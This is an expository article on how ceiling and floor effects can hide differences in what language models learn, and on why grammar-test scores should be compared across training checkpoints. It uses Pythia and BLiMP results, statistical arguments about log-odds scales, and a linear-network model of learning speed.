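# Ceiling effects in evaluating what neural networks have learned, and why results should be compared across training checkpoints

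## Training, checkpoints and test scores

Researchers usually judge what a neural network has learned by testing it once, after training has ended. They can also test checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Comparing results across checkpoints shows when each ability appeared and whether it lasted, which a single test at the end cannot show. Most work on this subject concerns language models, which are networks that assign probabilities to the words of a text, and much of it concerns grammar.

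A finished language model could score 99% on two patterns of English that it learned at very different times. It might have reached 99% on subject-verb agreement (*the key to the cabinet is*, not *are*) after a hundredth of its training, but on *let alone* (*I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one*) only near the end. This example is constructed, but both halves have counterparts in Pythia, a family of open language models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Pythia model with one billion parameters got fewer than 2% of agreement items right at step 512 of 143,000, and 99.0% at step 2,000, which is 1.4% of the way through training. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger Pythia model on what *let alone* implies, in this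 example that a tiny rock is easier to lift than a huge one. That model finished at 98.9%, but its accuracy on *let alone* and three similar expressions rose above chance only well after its scores on general grammar tests had levelled off.

The final score shows only that the finished model handles both patterns on nearly all of the test items, which may be enough for somebody who just wants to use the model. It does not show how much text the model needed to learn each pattern, or whether the ability held steady afterward. In Yao and colleagues' model, for example, the agreement score fell from 99.0% to 94.8% by the end of training, and the errors were in sentences where a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb.

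Equal final scores on two patterns do not necessarily mean that a network learned them equally. It may have learned both at the same pace, or it may have learned one far sooner and caught up completely on the other by the end of training. The finished network may also still handle one pattern better, with a test too easy to show the difference, which is a ceiling effect. A linguist who asks whether some grammars are harder for networks to learn will care about a slow start even if the gap later closed, whereas an engineer choosing between finished models will care only about a gap that remains.

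### Training in steps

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first predictions are random too. At each training step, a program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted the words, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen used batches of 256 sequences with 128 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each step covered 32,768 tokens, and a full run of a million steps covered about 33 billion.

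The training text held only 5.1 billion tokens, so the network went through it more than six times. A plot of learning against "data" may use either the amount of text or the amount of exposure, which counts each repeat. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a thousand-word article, which gives ten thousand words of exposure when read ten times.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step, which researchers can later load and test as they would the finished model. Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 steps apart at the end, because the most visible changes come early. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens that their models generated were *the*, a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the generated passages contained the phrase *of the first*. By step 10,000, one hundredth of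 the way through, the models generally produced coherent sentences. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, likewise found that the largest Pythia they examined made most of its gains in grammar within the first 4–5% of training. Pythia is trained on about 300 billion tokens, so even the 2,000 steps that Yao and colleagues' model took to learn agreement amount to about 4 billion tokens.

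Checkpoints spaced too far apart miss the early period of training. *minicons* (2022) reports grammar scores for the MultiBERTs, a set of repeated training runs of the older language model BERT, at intervals of 20,000 steps. Scores on number and gender agreement already matched those of the finished BERT by step 20,000. Because this learning happened within the first interval, the order in which the models learned those patterns can't be determined from these scores.

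Training also involves chance. Each run's starting weights and data order depend on a random number called the seed. Yao and colleagues compared ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained with different seeds and found agreement scores from 88.5% to 100% at step 2,000. All ten had the same architecture, so a gap of a few points between two single runs can be due to chance.

Despite all this, researchers still commonly test only the final model, a practice called endpoint evaluation. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, gathers scores from 25 papers on one widely used grammar test, all for fully trained models. Bunzeck and Zarrieß wrote that learning curves were neglected mainly because of a shortage of models with closely spaced checkpoints. That shortage has eased, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) draws on four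 groups of models with public checkpoints: Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360. BabyLM, a yearly competition in training models on small amounts of text, now requires entrants to submit checkpoints. Its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), specifies one for every million words up to 10 million, then one for every 10 million up to 100 million, with wider intervals after that in the larger tracks.

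### Loss, surprisal and perplexity

Training reduces an error called the loss. A language model's loss is calculated from the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that occurred. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits, so words that are less probable in context have higher surprisal. The loss is the average surprisal over many words, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.

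Suppose a model gives the words of a three-word text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2 bits. The perplexity is 2² = 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. In natural logarithms the average is 1.39, and e^1.39 is again about 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000.

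Loss and perplexity average over every token in a text, so they are poor measures of how well a model has learned a single pattern. If a pattern affects one token in a thousand and surprisal at those tokens drops from 5 bits to 1, the average falls by 0.004 bits and perplexity by about 0.3%. Measuring surprisal only at the affected tokens shows the full 4-bit drop.

### Testing a single pattern

Most grammar tests use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of them grammatical. *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. One pair is *The truck has clearly tipped over* and *The truck has ever tipped over*. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy is the share of pairs passed, and guessing yields 50%.

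The meaning of a low score depends on the scoring rule. Yao and colleagues counted an item as correct only if the model favoured *is* after *the key* and *are* after *the keys*. A model that always favours the singular verb therefore gets no items right, even though it gets half of the sentences right. The Pythia models behaved roughly this way at step 512, which is why they scored below 2%.

A probe looks at the inside of the network. While the network processes a sentence, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that later layers take as input. A researcher records them and trains a small separate classifier to read off some property, for example whether the subject is singular or plural. Success on new sentences means that the activations contain the information. The network may still make no use of it. (Usage is not uniform: Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*,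 apply the word "probe" to minimal-pair tests.)

Interchange interventions test whether a network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network on *The key to the cabinet* and on *The keys to the cabinet*, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and checks the prediction for the next word. If the prediction moves from *is* towards *are*, the activation helps to carry the subject's number to the verb. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) measure how often the swap makes the verb marking that fits the swapped-in subject more probable than the other marking. Yao and colleagues measure how far the swap shifts the probabilities.

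### One run or two

Checkpoint comparisons come in two designs. In the one-run design, researchers train a single network and test each checkpoint on two or more patterns. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* with small models trained for 2,000 steps. The table gives the models' accuracies for determiner-noun agreement (*this sketch*, not *this sketches*) and one form of subject-verb agreement (*Paula references Robert*, not *Paula reference Robert*), next to the training loss.

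| Training step | Determiner-noun agreement | Subject-verb agreement | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 54% | 7.59 |
| 200 | 17% | 51% | 6.78 |
| 300 | 28% | 57% | 6.12 |
| 400 | 44% | 64% | 5.59 |
| 500 | 70% | 70% | 5.44 |
| 600 | 72% | 82% | 4.91 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 90% | 4.00 |

At step 2,000 the patterns look equally well learned. At step 400 they were 20 points apart, and at step 100 the model still favoured the wrong noun in about four pairs out of five. The curves also meet at step 500 and then separate again, so a single intermediate checkpoint can be misleading, as the last one can. The loss falls at every checkpoint in the table, but it does not show which pattern is improving. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity falls from about 2,000 to about 55.

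This example has two limitations. First, the accuracies appear to come only from the pairs whose key phrase never occurred word for word in the training text. Over the complete sets, determiner-noun agreement started behind subject-verb agreement but finished slightly ahead, with a late average of 95.7% against 92.5%. Second, Muckatira and colleagues chose sets on which they could observe learning. They first discarded 46 of BLiMP's 67 sets because the model either did well on them almost at once or never did well. The example therefore shows that such gaps occur, but it is little evidence of how common they are.

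The one-run design is attractive because it compares both patterns in the same network, with the same weights, training text and number of steps. However, the patterns differ in how often they occur in the text. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 networks from different seeds and found that they acquired grammatical abilities in a similar order, but could not tell whether some abilities came late because they were complex or because they were rare. Rarity can matter a great deal. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, replaced 1% of a 100-million-token training text with synthetic documents that contained about 3,000 examples of a chosen pattern. For one pattern, involving *only* and words such as *ever*, final accuracy rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. With 1% of untargeted synthetic text it was 17.0%, so the improvement came from the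 added examples.

The two-run design controls for frequency. Researchers prepare two versions of the same text, each containing one of the patterns, and train a separate network on each. Kallini and colleagues did this with English and a series of altered versions of it. In one, the marker for a verb's number comes four words after the verb instead of directly after it. Such a rule can apply to the same verbs in both versions, so the two patterns can occur equally often. Researchers then compare the two networks at the same training step.

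This control compares two sets of weights, so chance differences between runs affect the result. Kallini and colleagues trained five networks per language for this reason. The networks must also share an architecture, since different architectures learn at different paces and, as *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, are not directly comparable at identical time points. Perplexity needs particular care because each network is tested on sentences in its own version of the language. If one version is inherently harder to predict, its network will have the higher perplexity at every checkpoint, however well it has learned the rules.

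## How a ceiling hides a difference

In either design, two patterns can finish with nearly equal scores because both scores are close to the limit of the scale. A ceiling effect hides differences among scores near the top of a scale, and a floor effect hides them near the bottom. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so once a network gets almost everything right, further learning barely changes the score.

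### One gap at two heights

Suppose a network knows a pattern with strength *s*, and its chance of getting a test item right is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−s). The strength is then the log-odds of a right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At strength 0 the network is guessing. The table shows the accuracy at four strengths and how precisely a 200-item test would measure it. The standard error is how far a measured score typically differs from the true accuracy *p* by chance, and for *n* independent items it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

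| Strength | Accuracy | Expected errors on 200 items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 88% | 24 | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 3.6 | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.5 | 0.35 points |

In both of the following pairs, the odds of a right answer are 7.4 times as high for the stronger pattern. Yet accuracy differs by 38 percentage points between patterns with strengths 0 and 2, and by only 1.6 points between those with strengths 4 and 6.

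On the 200-item test, the 38-point gap is nine times its standard error, so it is easy to detect. The 1.6-point gap is about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually want at least two. A typical result would be four errors on the weaker pattern and none on the stronger. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if the network had learned both patterns equally well, four errors would all fall on the same pattern one time in eight. In about one test in twelve, the weaker pattern would score as high as the stronger or higher.

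The stronger pattern also has a 61% chance of a perfect score, for which the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's interval, which still has a nonzero width when the score is 0% or 100%. For 200 right answers out of 200, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 98.1% to 100%, which includes the weaker pattern's true accuracy of 98.2%.

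A longer test makes the difference easier to detect. With 1,000 items, as in each BLiMP set, the expected errors are 18 and 2.5, and the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. This calculation assumes the items are independent, but a model often gets items that share a template right or wrong together.

### What ceilings do to statistical tests

Dictionaries of statistics describe a ceiling effect as a bunching of scores near the maximum, or as a loss of variation there. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, give a more exact definition. They start from the idea of an essential maximum, a value that stays the same whatever one adds to it. The speed of light is an example, because adding another velocity to it gives the speed of light again. A score has a ceiling effect if four things happen as the underlying quantity grows without limit:

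- The expected score approaches the maximum.
- A fixed increase in the underlying quantity adds less and less to the expected score, and in the limit adds nothing.
- The variance of the score approaches zero.
- The distribution of scores becomes more and more lopsided.

The log-odds example meets all four conditions. The condition that hides differences is the shrinking gain, which is also the only one that follows directly from the measurement theory. The other three depend on the distribution. For example, one of the distributions that Šimkovic and Träuble studied becomes less lopsided near its boundary.

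A scale with a hard ceiling records every value above its limit as the limit, while one with a soft ceiling compresses values gradually. A grammar test has both. Each item has a hard ceiling, because it counts as right whether the network favours the grammatical sentence slightly or overwhelmingly. Averaging over easy and difficult items produces the soft ceiling in the table.

Šimkovic and Träuble then simulated how floor and ceiling effects change the results of statistical tests. In the simplest design, they drew two groups of 50 scores with a fixed underlying difference, moved both groups towards the boundary, and counted how often each test found the difference. They did this 10,000 times per setting with six kinds of distribution, and also tried three groups of 33 and four groups of 25. Most runs used a floor, since a ceiling is its mirror image.

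In most settings the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, although the true difference never changed. Some tests failed sooner than others. With gamma-distributed scores, Welch's *t*-test, a standard comparison of two means, found the difference up to 6.9 percentage points less often on raw scores than on their logarithms. A trimmed *t*-test, which discards extreme scores, found it up to 20 points less often.

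The case closest to a grammar test was a count of right answers out of seven. A test based on ranks did best in that case, with a *t*-test on log-odds up to 25.3 points behind it and the trimmed test up to 49.9 points behind. Šimkovic and Träuble acknowledge that other settings would give larger or smaller gaps, but the general decline appeared across the settings they used.

A ceiling can also make a wrong result look more certain, which is worse than low power. With some distributions, the estimated difference shrank towards zero while its confidence interval narrowed. Near the boundary, a Bayesian *t*-test, which compares "no difference" with "some difference", always came to favour "no difference". An equivalence test, which researchers use to show that two groups are practically the same, also came to indicate equivalence there for three of the six distributions. Two patterns at 99%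 could therefore pass a formal test of equality because of the ceiling alone.

High scores alone don't prove that a ceiling has hidden a difference. In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and Schnall blamed a ceiling effect because many participants had given the highest rating. Šimkovic and Träuble fitted a model of the rating scale to both data sets and found it highly unlikely that the ceiling had hidden an effect of the original size. Researchers who blame a ceiling for a missing difference in network results can likewise calculate whether it would have hidden a difference of the expected size.

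### Gaps that depend on the scale

Ceilings are an extreme case of a wider problem. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains it with an invented memory experiment. People study material under two conditions and recall it after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall is better in condition A at both delays, and it drops more between the two delays in condition B. Psychologists call this an interaction, because the effect of the delay depends on the condition. The interaction does not by itself show that people forget faster in condition B.

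Loftus drew four curves that might link the quality of a memory to the chance of recalling it, and applied each to the same recall scores. On all four, better memories meant better recall. Two of the curves implied that memory quality declined faster in condition B, one that it declined equally fast in both conditions, and one that it declined more slowly in condition B.

The same thing happens in the log-odds example. Strengths 0 and 2 can stand for two patterns at an early checkpoint, and strengths 4 and 6 for the same patterns at a later one. The accuracy gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 1.6, while the log-odds gap stays at 2. The ratio of error rates grows, from 4.2 times as many errors on the weaker pattern to 7.3 times as many. Whether the weaker pattern is catching up, keeping pace or falling behind therefore depends on the scale.

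The order of the scores doesn't depend on the scale, so if more knowledge always means a higher score, researchers can still tell which pattern was ahead at a given checkpoint. They can also rely on a crossover, in which one pattern leads early and the other late, because no order-preserving change of scale can remove it. Muckatira and colleagues' two agreement patterns crossed in this way on the complete test sets. Rescaling also doesn't change the number of steps a pattern needs to reach a fixed score, but it may change how patterns compare on the area under the learning curve.

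Loftus assumed that one curve links knowledge to score in every condition. That may not hold for grammar tests, which usually use separate items for each grammatical pattern. If one set is easier, even the ranking of two patterns at a single checkpoint may reflect item difficulty rather than what the network has learned.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if a change of scale could eliminate it. In their simplest example, which involves no ceiling, two increases that are equal in km/h save different amounts of time. On a 100 km trip, a driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while one who speeds up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

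They also surveyed psychologists' awareness of the problem 33 years after Loftus's paper. None of 14 introductory statistics textbooks mentioned it. Of 100 people who judged invented results, only four recognised the removable interaction. These respondents came from an Amsterdam psychology department and a seminar on formal models, so they probably knew more about the problem than most psychologists. The 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* contained 66 significant two-by-two interactions, only four of which were clear or apparent crossovers, and none of its articles cited Loftus.

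Researchers may not be able to avoid these problems by choosing the right scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single right scale exists, because a quantity that looks basic in one model may be a nonlinear function of something more basic. Log-odds are convenient for networks, but nobody has shown that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in knowledge. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest trying several plausible scales, or matching groups so that they start from the same score. For checkpoints, matching could mean finding the training step at which each pattern reaches 70% and comparing how the scores change afterward.

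Ceilings can also create false interactions. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulated two groups in which a predictor had the same effect, then capped the scores. With ordinary regression, the estimated effect was weaker in the group nearer the cap. The false interaction disappeared when they used a model that treats a top score as "this value or higher".

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, found that linear models of right-or-wrong outcomes often produce false interactions, especially when the success rate is far from 50%. Grammar scores are usually far from 50% late in training, so a linear regression of accuracy on pattern and training step is a poor way to show that a network learns two patterns at different rates. Logistic regression, which works in log-odds, is safer if the true ceiling is 100%.

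### Ceiling or convergence

Two patterns that end at strengths 4 and 6 can get nearly equal scores because the test has a ceiling. A better test of the final model will reveal the difference. If both patterns end at strength 6, however, they have converged, and no test of the finished network's knowledge can tell them apart.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for whole benchmarks. It examined 60 and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the five best models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Those models may all have mastered the task, or the test may be too coarse to rank them. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the index used to measure saturation divides the gap between models' scores by a standard error that shrinks as the test gets larger.

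One way to check whether a ceiling is hiding a difference is to test with harder items. If they lower both strengths by 4, strengths of 4 and 6 become 0 and 2, and the 38-point gap reappears.

A continuous score can also reveal the difference. Suppose each item yields a margin, equal to the pattern's strength plus random variation between items, and the network gets the item right if the margin is above zero. With the kind of variation that produces the accuracies in the table, the average margins of the two patterns differ by 2, with a standard error of 0.18. This gap is 11 standard errors, compared with 1.5 for accuracy on the same 200 items.

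For a real minimal pair, the margin could be the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses both kinds of score on prompts that contain two first names, one of them repeated, where the model should continue with the name that occurs once. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which that name gets the higher logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible next word. The continuous score is the average difference between the two names' logits.

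Convergence is harder to establish. Two learning curves that differ early and touch at the end are what Wagenmakers and colleagues call a borderline case. If the curves really touch, they will still touch after any change of scale. But tests near a ceiling rarely detect small differences, so the lack of a significant difference there is poor evidence that the curves touch.

Perplexity is more useful here because it has no ceiling at 100%. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) compares networks trained on English and Japanese with networks trained on altered versions that are implausible as human languages. In the last of 12 epochs, or passes through the training text, the networks had similar perplexities on the real and altered versions. Over all 12 epochs, real English was significantly easier to learn in all five comparisons, but real Japanese showed no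 such advantage.

The English result looks like convergence, with two reservations. Each comparison over all epochs used 72 perplexities per version, but these came from only six networks, so they were not independent. Perplexity could also hide a lasting difference on a few tokens.

*Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that a difference faded similarly in experiments with natural languages and shuffled versions of them. The control condition differed significantly from the others early in training, but for some languages, especially French, Italian and Portuguese, the difference later shrank or lost significance. In every language except Italian, the natural version still had the lowest average perplexity at every checkpoint, so the gap for French and Portuguese seems to have narrowed but not closed.

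### Cases that blur the distinction

Wrong answer keys can put a ceiling below 100%. If 3% of a test's minimal pairs have the wrong sentence marked as grammatical, a network with perfect knowledge scores 97%. Patterns with strengths 4 and 6 score 95.3% and 96.8%. Someone who assumed a ceiling of 100% would think both had room to improve, and would find a gap of 0.4 instead of 2 after converting the scores to log-odds. The average margin is affected much less, with a gap of 1.9.

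Labelling errors can also create a difference in scores. If 1% of the pairs are mislabelled for one pattern and 4% for the other, a network that has mastered both will score 99% and 96%. Comparing checkpoints does not remove this difference, because every checkpoint is tested on the same mislabelled pairs.

Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as the ceiling instead of assuming it is 100%. But models can cluster well below the true limit because they share a weakness, and a later generation may score higher. Faulty tests can produce the same clustering. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rejected correct solutions. The only way to tell these cases apart is to inspect the items that the best models fail.

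Harder items may change what the test measures. Putting extra nouns between a subject and its verb makes agreement harder, but it also tests whether the network can ignore the wrong noun. If two patterns differ only on the harder items, a linguist who counts ignoring the wrong noun as part of knowing agreement will see an instrument ceiling on the easier items, while one who treats it as a separate skill may say that the patterns converged.

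Margins have a similar weakness. A network may strongly favour one verb form because it is common, so a larger margin does not always mean the network has learned the rule better.

### The argument for checkpoints

The argument for comparing checkpoints has four premises:

1. The question is how readily a network learns each pattern.
2. Patterns that a network learns at different speeds can finish with equal scores, as the two agreement patterns in the previous section's table did.
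3. If two patterns have converged, testing the final model on them cannot recover the difference in speed.
4. At some saved checkpoint, the patterns still differed and the test was sensitive enough to show it.

If all four hold, a researcher who tests only the final model will miss a difference in learning that the checkpoints contain.

The claim about convergence is true almost by definition, but it applies only to tests of how well the network knows the patterns. The final weights might still reflect the order of learning in other ways, such as how easily further training erases each pattern. The perplexity results above are at best suggestive evidence of how often patterns converge. Whether a suitable checkpoint exists depends on how closely the checkpoints are spaced.

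The argument also does not show why two patterns differ at a checkpoint. One may be rarer in the training text or have easier test items, and scores also fluctuate between checkpoints. In one set of 12 comparisons in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), half changed sign when scores were averaged over several checkpoints instead of taken from one.

When the worry is an instrument ceiling, a better final test should come first, because harder items and continuous scores take less work than testing dozens of checkpoints. A better final test cannot help with convergence, however, because the knowledge no longer differs by the end of training.

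Even where a difference remains at the end of training, it may be the reverse of the earlier one. On Muckatira and colleagues' complete sets, a perfect final test would probably still have put determiner-noun agreement ahead, but that result would not have shown that it had started behind. A final test measures how much a network has learned, and a network that learned one pattern early may still end up better at another.

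### Floors at early checkpoints

An untrained network scores about 50% on minimal pairs whatever the pattern, so the first checkpoints may also show no difference. The network may have learned nothing about either pattern, or it may have learned something the test is too demanding to detect.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares easier and more demanding tests on training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. On analogies, the model either chose between given answers or produced its own. On word prediction, the researchers either read the word's probability directly from the model or asked the model about it in words. The easier methods, choosing an answer and reading the probability, gave higher scores earlier in training. On word prediction, scores from reading the probability soon levelled off at a high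 value, while scores from asking the model kept rising. Scores on an easy test rise above the floor sooner but may also reach the ceiling sooner, so a study of a whole training run may need tests of more than one difficulty.

Accuracy can also fall below 50%. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Pythia models favoured the repeated name early in training, and their accuracy fell below chance before rising back through 50%. A checkpoint saved at that crossing would have the same accuracy as an untrained network, even though the model had already learned a lot, including an incorrect preference for the repeated name that it was starting to lose. The public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this period, so the researchers used a separately trained model with a checkpoint every 50 steps to locate the low point more precisely.

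## What it means for one pattern to be easier to learn

Two learning curves can differ between the floor and the ceiling in when they start to rise, how steeply they climb and whether they later fall. Calling one pattern easier to learn than another reduces these differences to a single comparison. Researchers make this comparison in several ways, and the results can conflict.

### Pattern, learner and data

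Learnability is how easily a learner acquires a pattern from a given set of data. The learner includes the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure. The data include the amount of text, how often the pattern occurs in it, and anything else in the text that might help the network learn the pattern. A claim about learnability is incomplete unless it specifies the pattern, the learner and the data, because changing the learner or the data can change how easily the pattern is learned.

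In Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment on *only* and *ever*, accuracy rose sharply with added examples while the architecture stayed the same, which shows the effect of the data. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) instead varies the learner's starting point, by training small models on one language, spelled out in speech sounds, before introducing English. Models that began with German or Persian had a short-lived early advantage in English vocabulary. Of the starting languages tested, those two have the sounds closest to English, which fits the idea that the earlier training sped up the later learning.

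A network can represent a pattern if some setting of its weights would produce it, but the pattern is hard to learn if training takes a long time to find that setting, or never finds it. The low score on *only* and *ever* was at least partly a failure to learn from that text, since the same architecture did far better with more examples.

Ease of learning also differs from final attainment, which is how well the network knows the pattern when training stops. Scivetti and colleagues tested *let alone* and similar expressions with plausible and implausible follow-up sentences. Accuracy followed a similar course over training for both, but finished higher for the plausible ones. This is the opposite of the case where a network learns two patterns at different speeds but ends up knowing them equally well.

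### Why equal endpoints can follow unequal learning

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how one simple kind of network learns. It receives an item, such as a canary, and must produce the item's properties, such as *can fly* and *can move*. The network has two layers of weights and is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. Its output is **W**²**W**¹**x**, where **x** represents the item and **W**¹ and **W**² are the tables of weights in the first and second layers.

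Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode links items that resemble each other with the properties they share. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants, another separates birds from fish, and a third separates flowers from trees. The strength *s* of a mode (its singular value) measures how much of the data it explains. The animal-plant mode is stronger than the bird-fish mode.

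Let *c* be how strongly the first layer carries a mode and *d* how strongly the second layer does. The network as a whole then carries it with strength *a* = *cd*, and learning is complete when *a* reaches *s*. Training adjusts each layer in proportion to the other layer's strength and to the amount still missing:

τ d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *a*) and τ d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *a*)

Here *t* is training time, counted in passes through the examples, and τ is a constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. If both layers start small, *c* and *d* are roughly equal, and the two equations combine into one:

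τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

Learning is slow at first because *a* is tiny, and slow again at the end because *s* − *a* is tiny. It is fastest when the mode is half learned. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*a*(*t*) = *s*·e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the starting value. If a mode starts at a small value ε, the time it needs to come within ε of its final strength is about

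*t* = (τ/*s*)·ln(*s*/ε)

Time is therefore almost inversely proportional to strength, with a small correction from the logarithm.

Suppose one mode has strength 3 and another has strength 1, both start at 0.001, and τ = 1. The table shows what share of its final value each mode has reached. The last column is for a shallow network, which has a single layer of weights.

| Time | Strength 3, deep network | Strength 1, deep network | Either mode, shallow network |
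|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.995% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The stronger mode is half learned at time 1.33 and the weaker one at 3.45. At time 2 they are 93 percentage points apart. By time 10 both are fully learned to within a few parts in a million, so no test of the finished network could determine which was learned first. This convergence occurs here without noise or a badly designed test.

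In the shallow network, a mode's strength *b* follows a different equation, τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*, so learning is fastest at the start and slows steadily. As a share of the final value, the two modes' curves differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shallow network can compute every function that the deep one can, since a single table of weights can equal the product **W**²**W**¹. Both networks are trained on the same data, but only the deep one learns the stronger mode much sooner than the weaker one. How much easier one mode is to learn than another therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

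The scale of the starting weights also affects when each mode is learned. With a starting value of one millionth instead of one thousandth, the half-way times become 2.49 and 6.91, and the gap between them doubles. The climb from 10% to 90% still takes 0.73 for the stronger mode and 2.20 for the weaker one. Smaller starting weights lengthen only the wait before the climb, which makes the learning look more sudden.

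Saxe and colleagues derived the solution for a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs, and starting weights that are small and roughly balanced between the layers. It does not cover a network that has already learned a lot when training begins. Language models are also nonlinear, and nobody can measure the "strength" of subject-verb agreement in them as a singular value. The solution proves that patterns learned at very different speeds can end up equally well learned, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models or how large the differences are.

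### Measures of learnability

The two deep-network curves are simple enough that we can calculate every common measure of learnability exactly. In the figures below, each mode is expressed as a fraction of its final value, from time 0 to time 10.

| Measure | Strength 3 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 100% | 100% |
| Best score | 100% | 100% |
| Time to reach 50% | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| Time to reach 90% | 1.70 | 4.55 |
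| Area under the curve (maximum 10) | 8.67 | 6.55 |
| Summed loss, rescaled | 1.17 | 2.95 |

The final and best scores measure attainment, so they don't show the difference at all. The stronger mode ranks ahead on all the other measures, but each of them has weaknesses.

**Steps to criterion.** The time to reach a fixed score is easy to understand, but it depends on the score chosen. The gap between the modes is 2.1 at a criterion of 50%, 2.9 at 90% and 3.7 at 99%. The measure is undefined for a pattern that never reaches the criterion. With real checkpoints, researchers know only that the score passed the criterion between two checkpoints, unless they fit a curve through the points.

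*No Second Run* (2026) fits such a curve in order to compare how much further training different models need. It fine-tunes each model on the same data from one field, such as mathematics, and fits a straight line to score against the logarithm of the amount of data:

score = *b* + *k*·log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

*N* is the amount of fine-tuning data so far, and *N*₀ is the amount at the first checkpoint tested. The score is *b* at that checkpoint and rises by *k* for every tenfold increase in data, so the amount needed to reach a target score *s*\* is *N*₀·10^((*s*\* − *b*)/*k*).

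Suppose one model starts at 60 and gains 5 points per tenfold increase in data, while another starts at 50 and gains 12. To reach 62, the first needs 2.5 times its initial data and the second needs 10 times. To reach 74, the first needs about 630 times and the second only 100 times. The target therefore determines which model learns the field more easily, and the straight line may not hold as far as a high target.

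The area under the learning curve uses the whole course of learning, so it doesn't require a criterion. It adds little for these two curves, because the area *above* each one (1.33 or 3.45) equals its half-way time. It is more informative when curves have odd shapes.

A plain average over checkpoints matches the area under the learning curve only if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints per run, and about 50 of them fall within the first 1% of training, so a plain average would give that 1% more than a fifth of the weight. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each checkpoint by the interval it covers, or they can choose a logarithmic time scale and say so.

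The **mean gap between curves** is the difference between the areas under them, divided by the length of training. Here it is 21 percentage points, but it depends on when training stops. For the same curves, it would be 50 points if training ended at time 3 and only 2 points if training ended at time 100.

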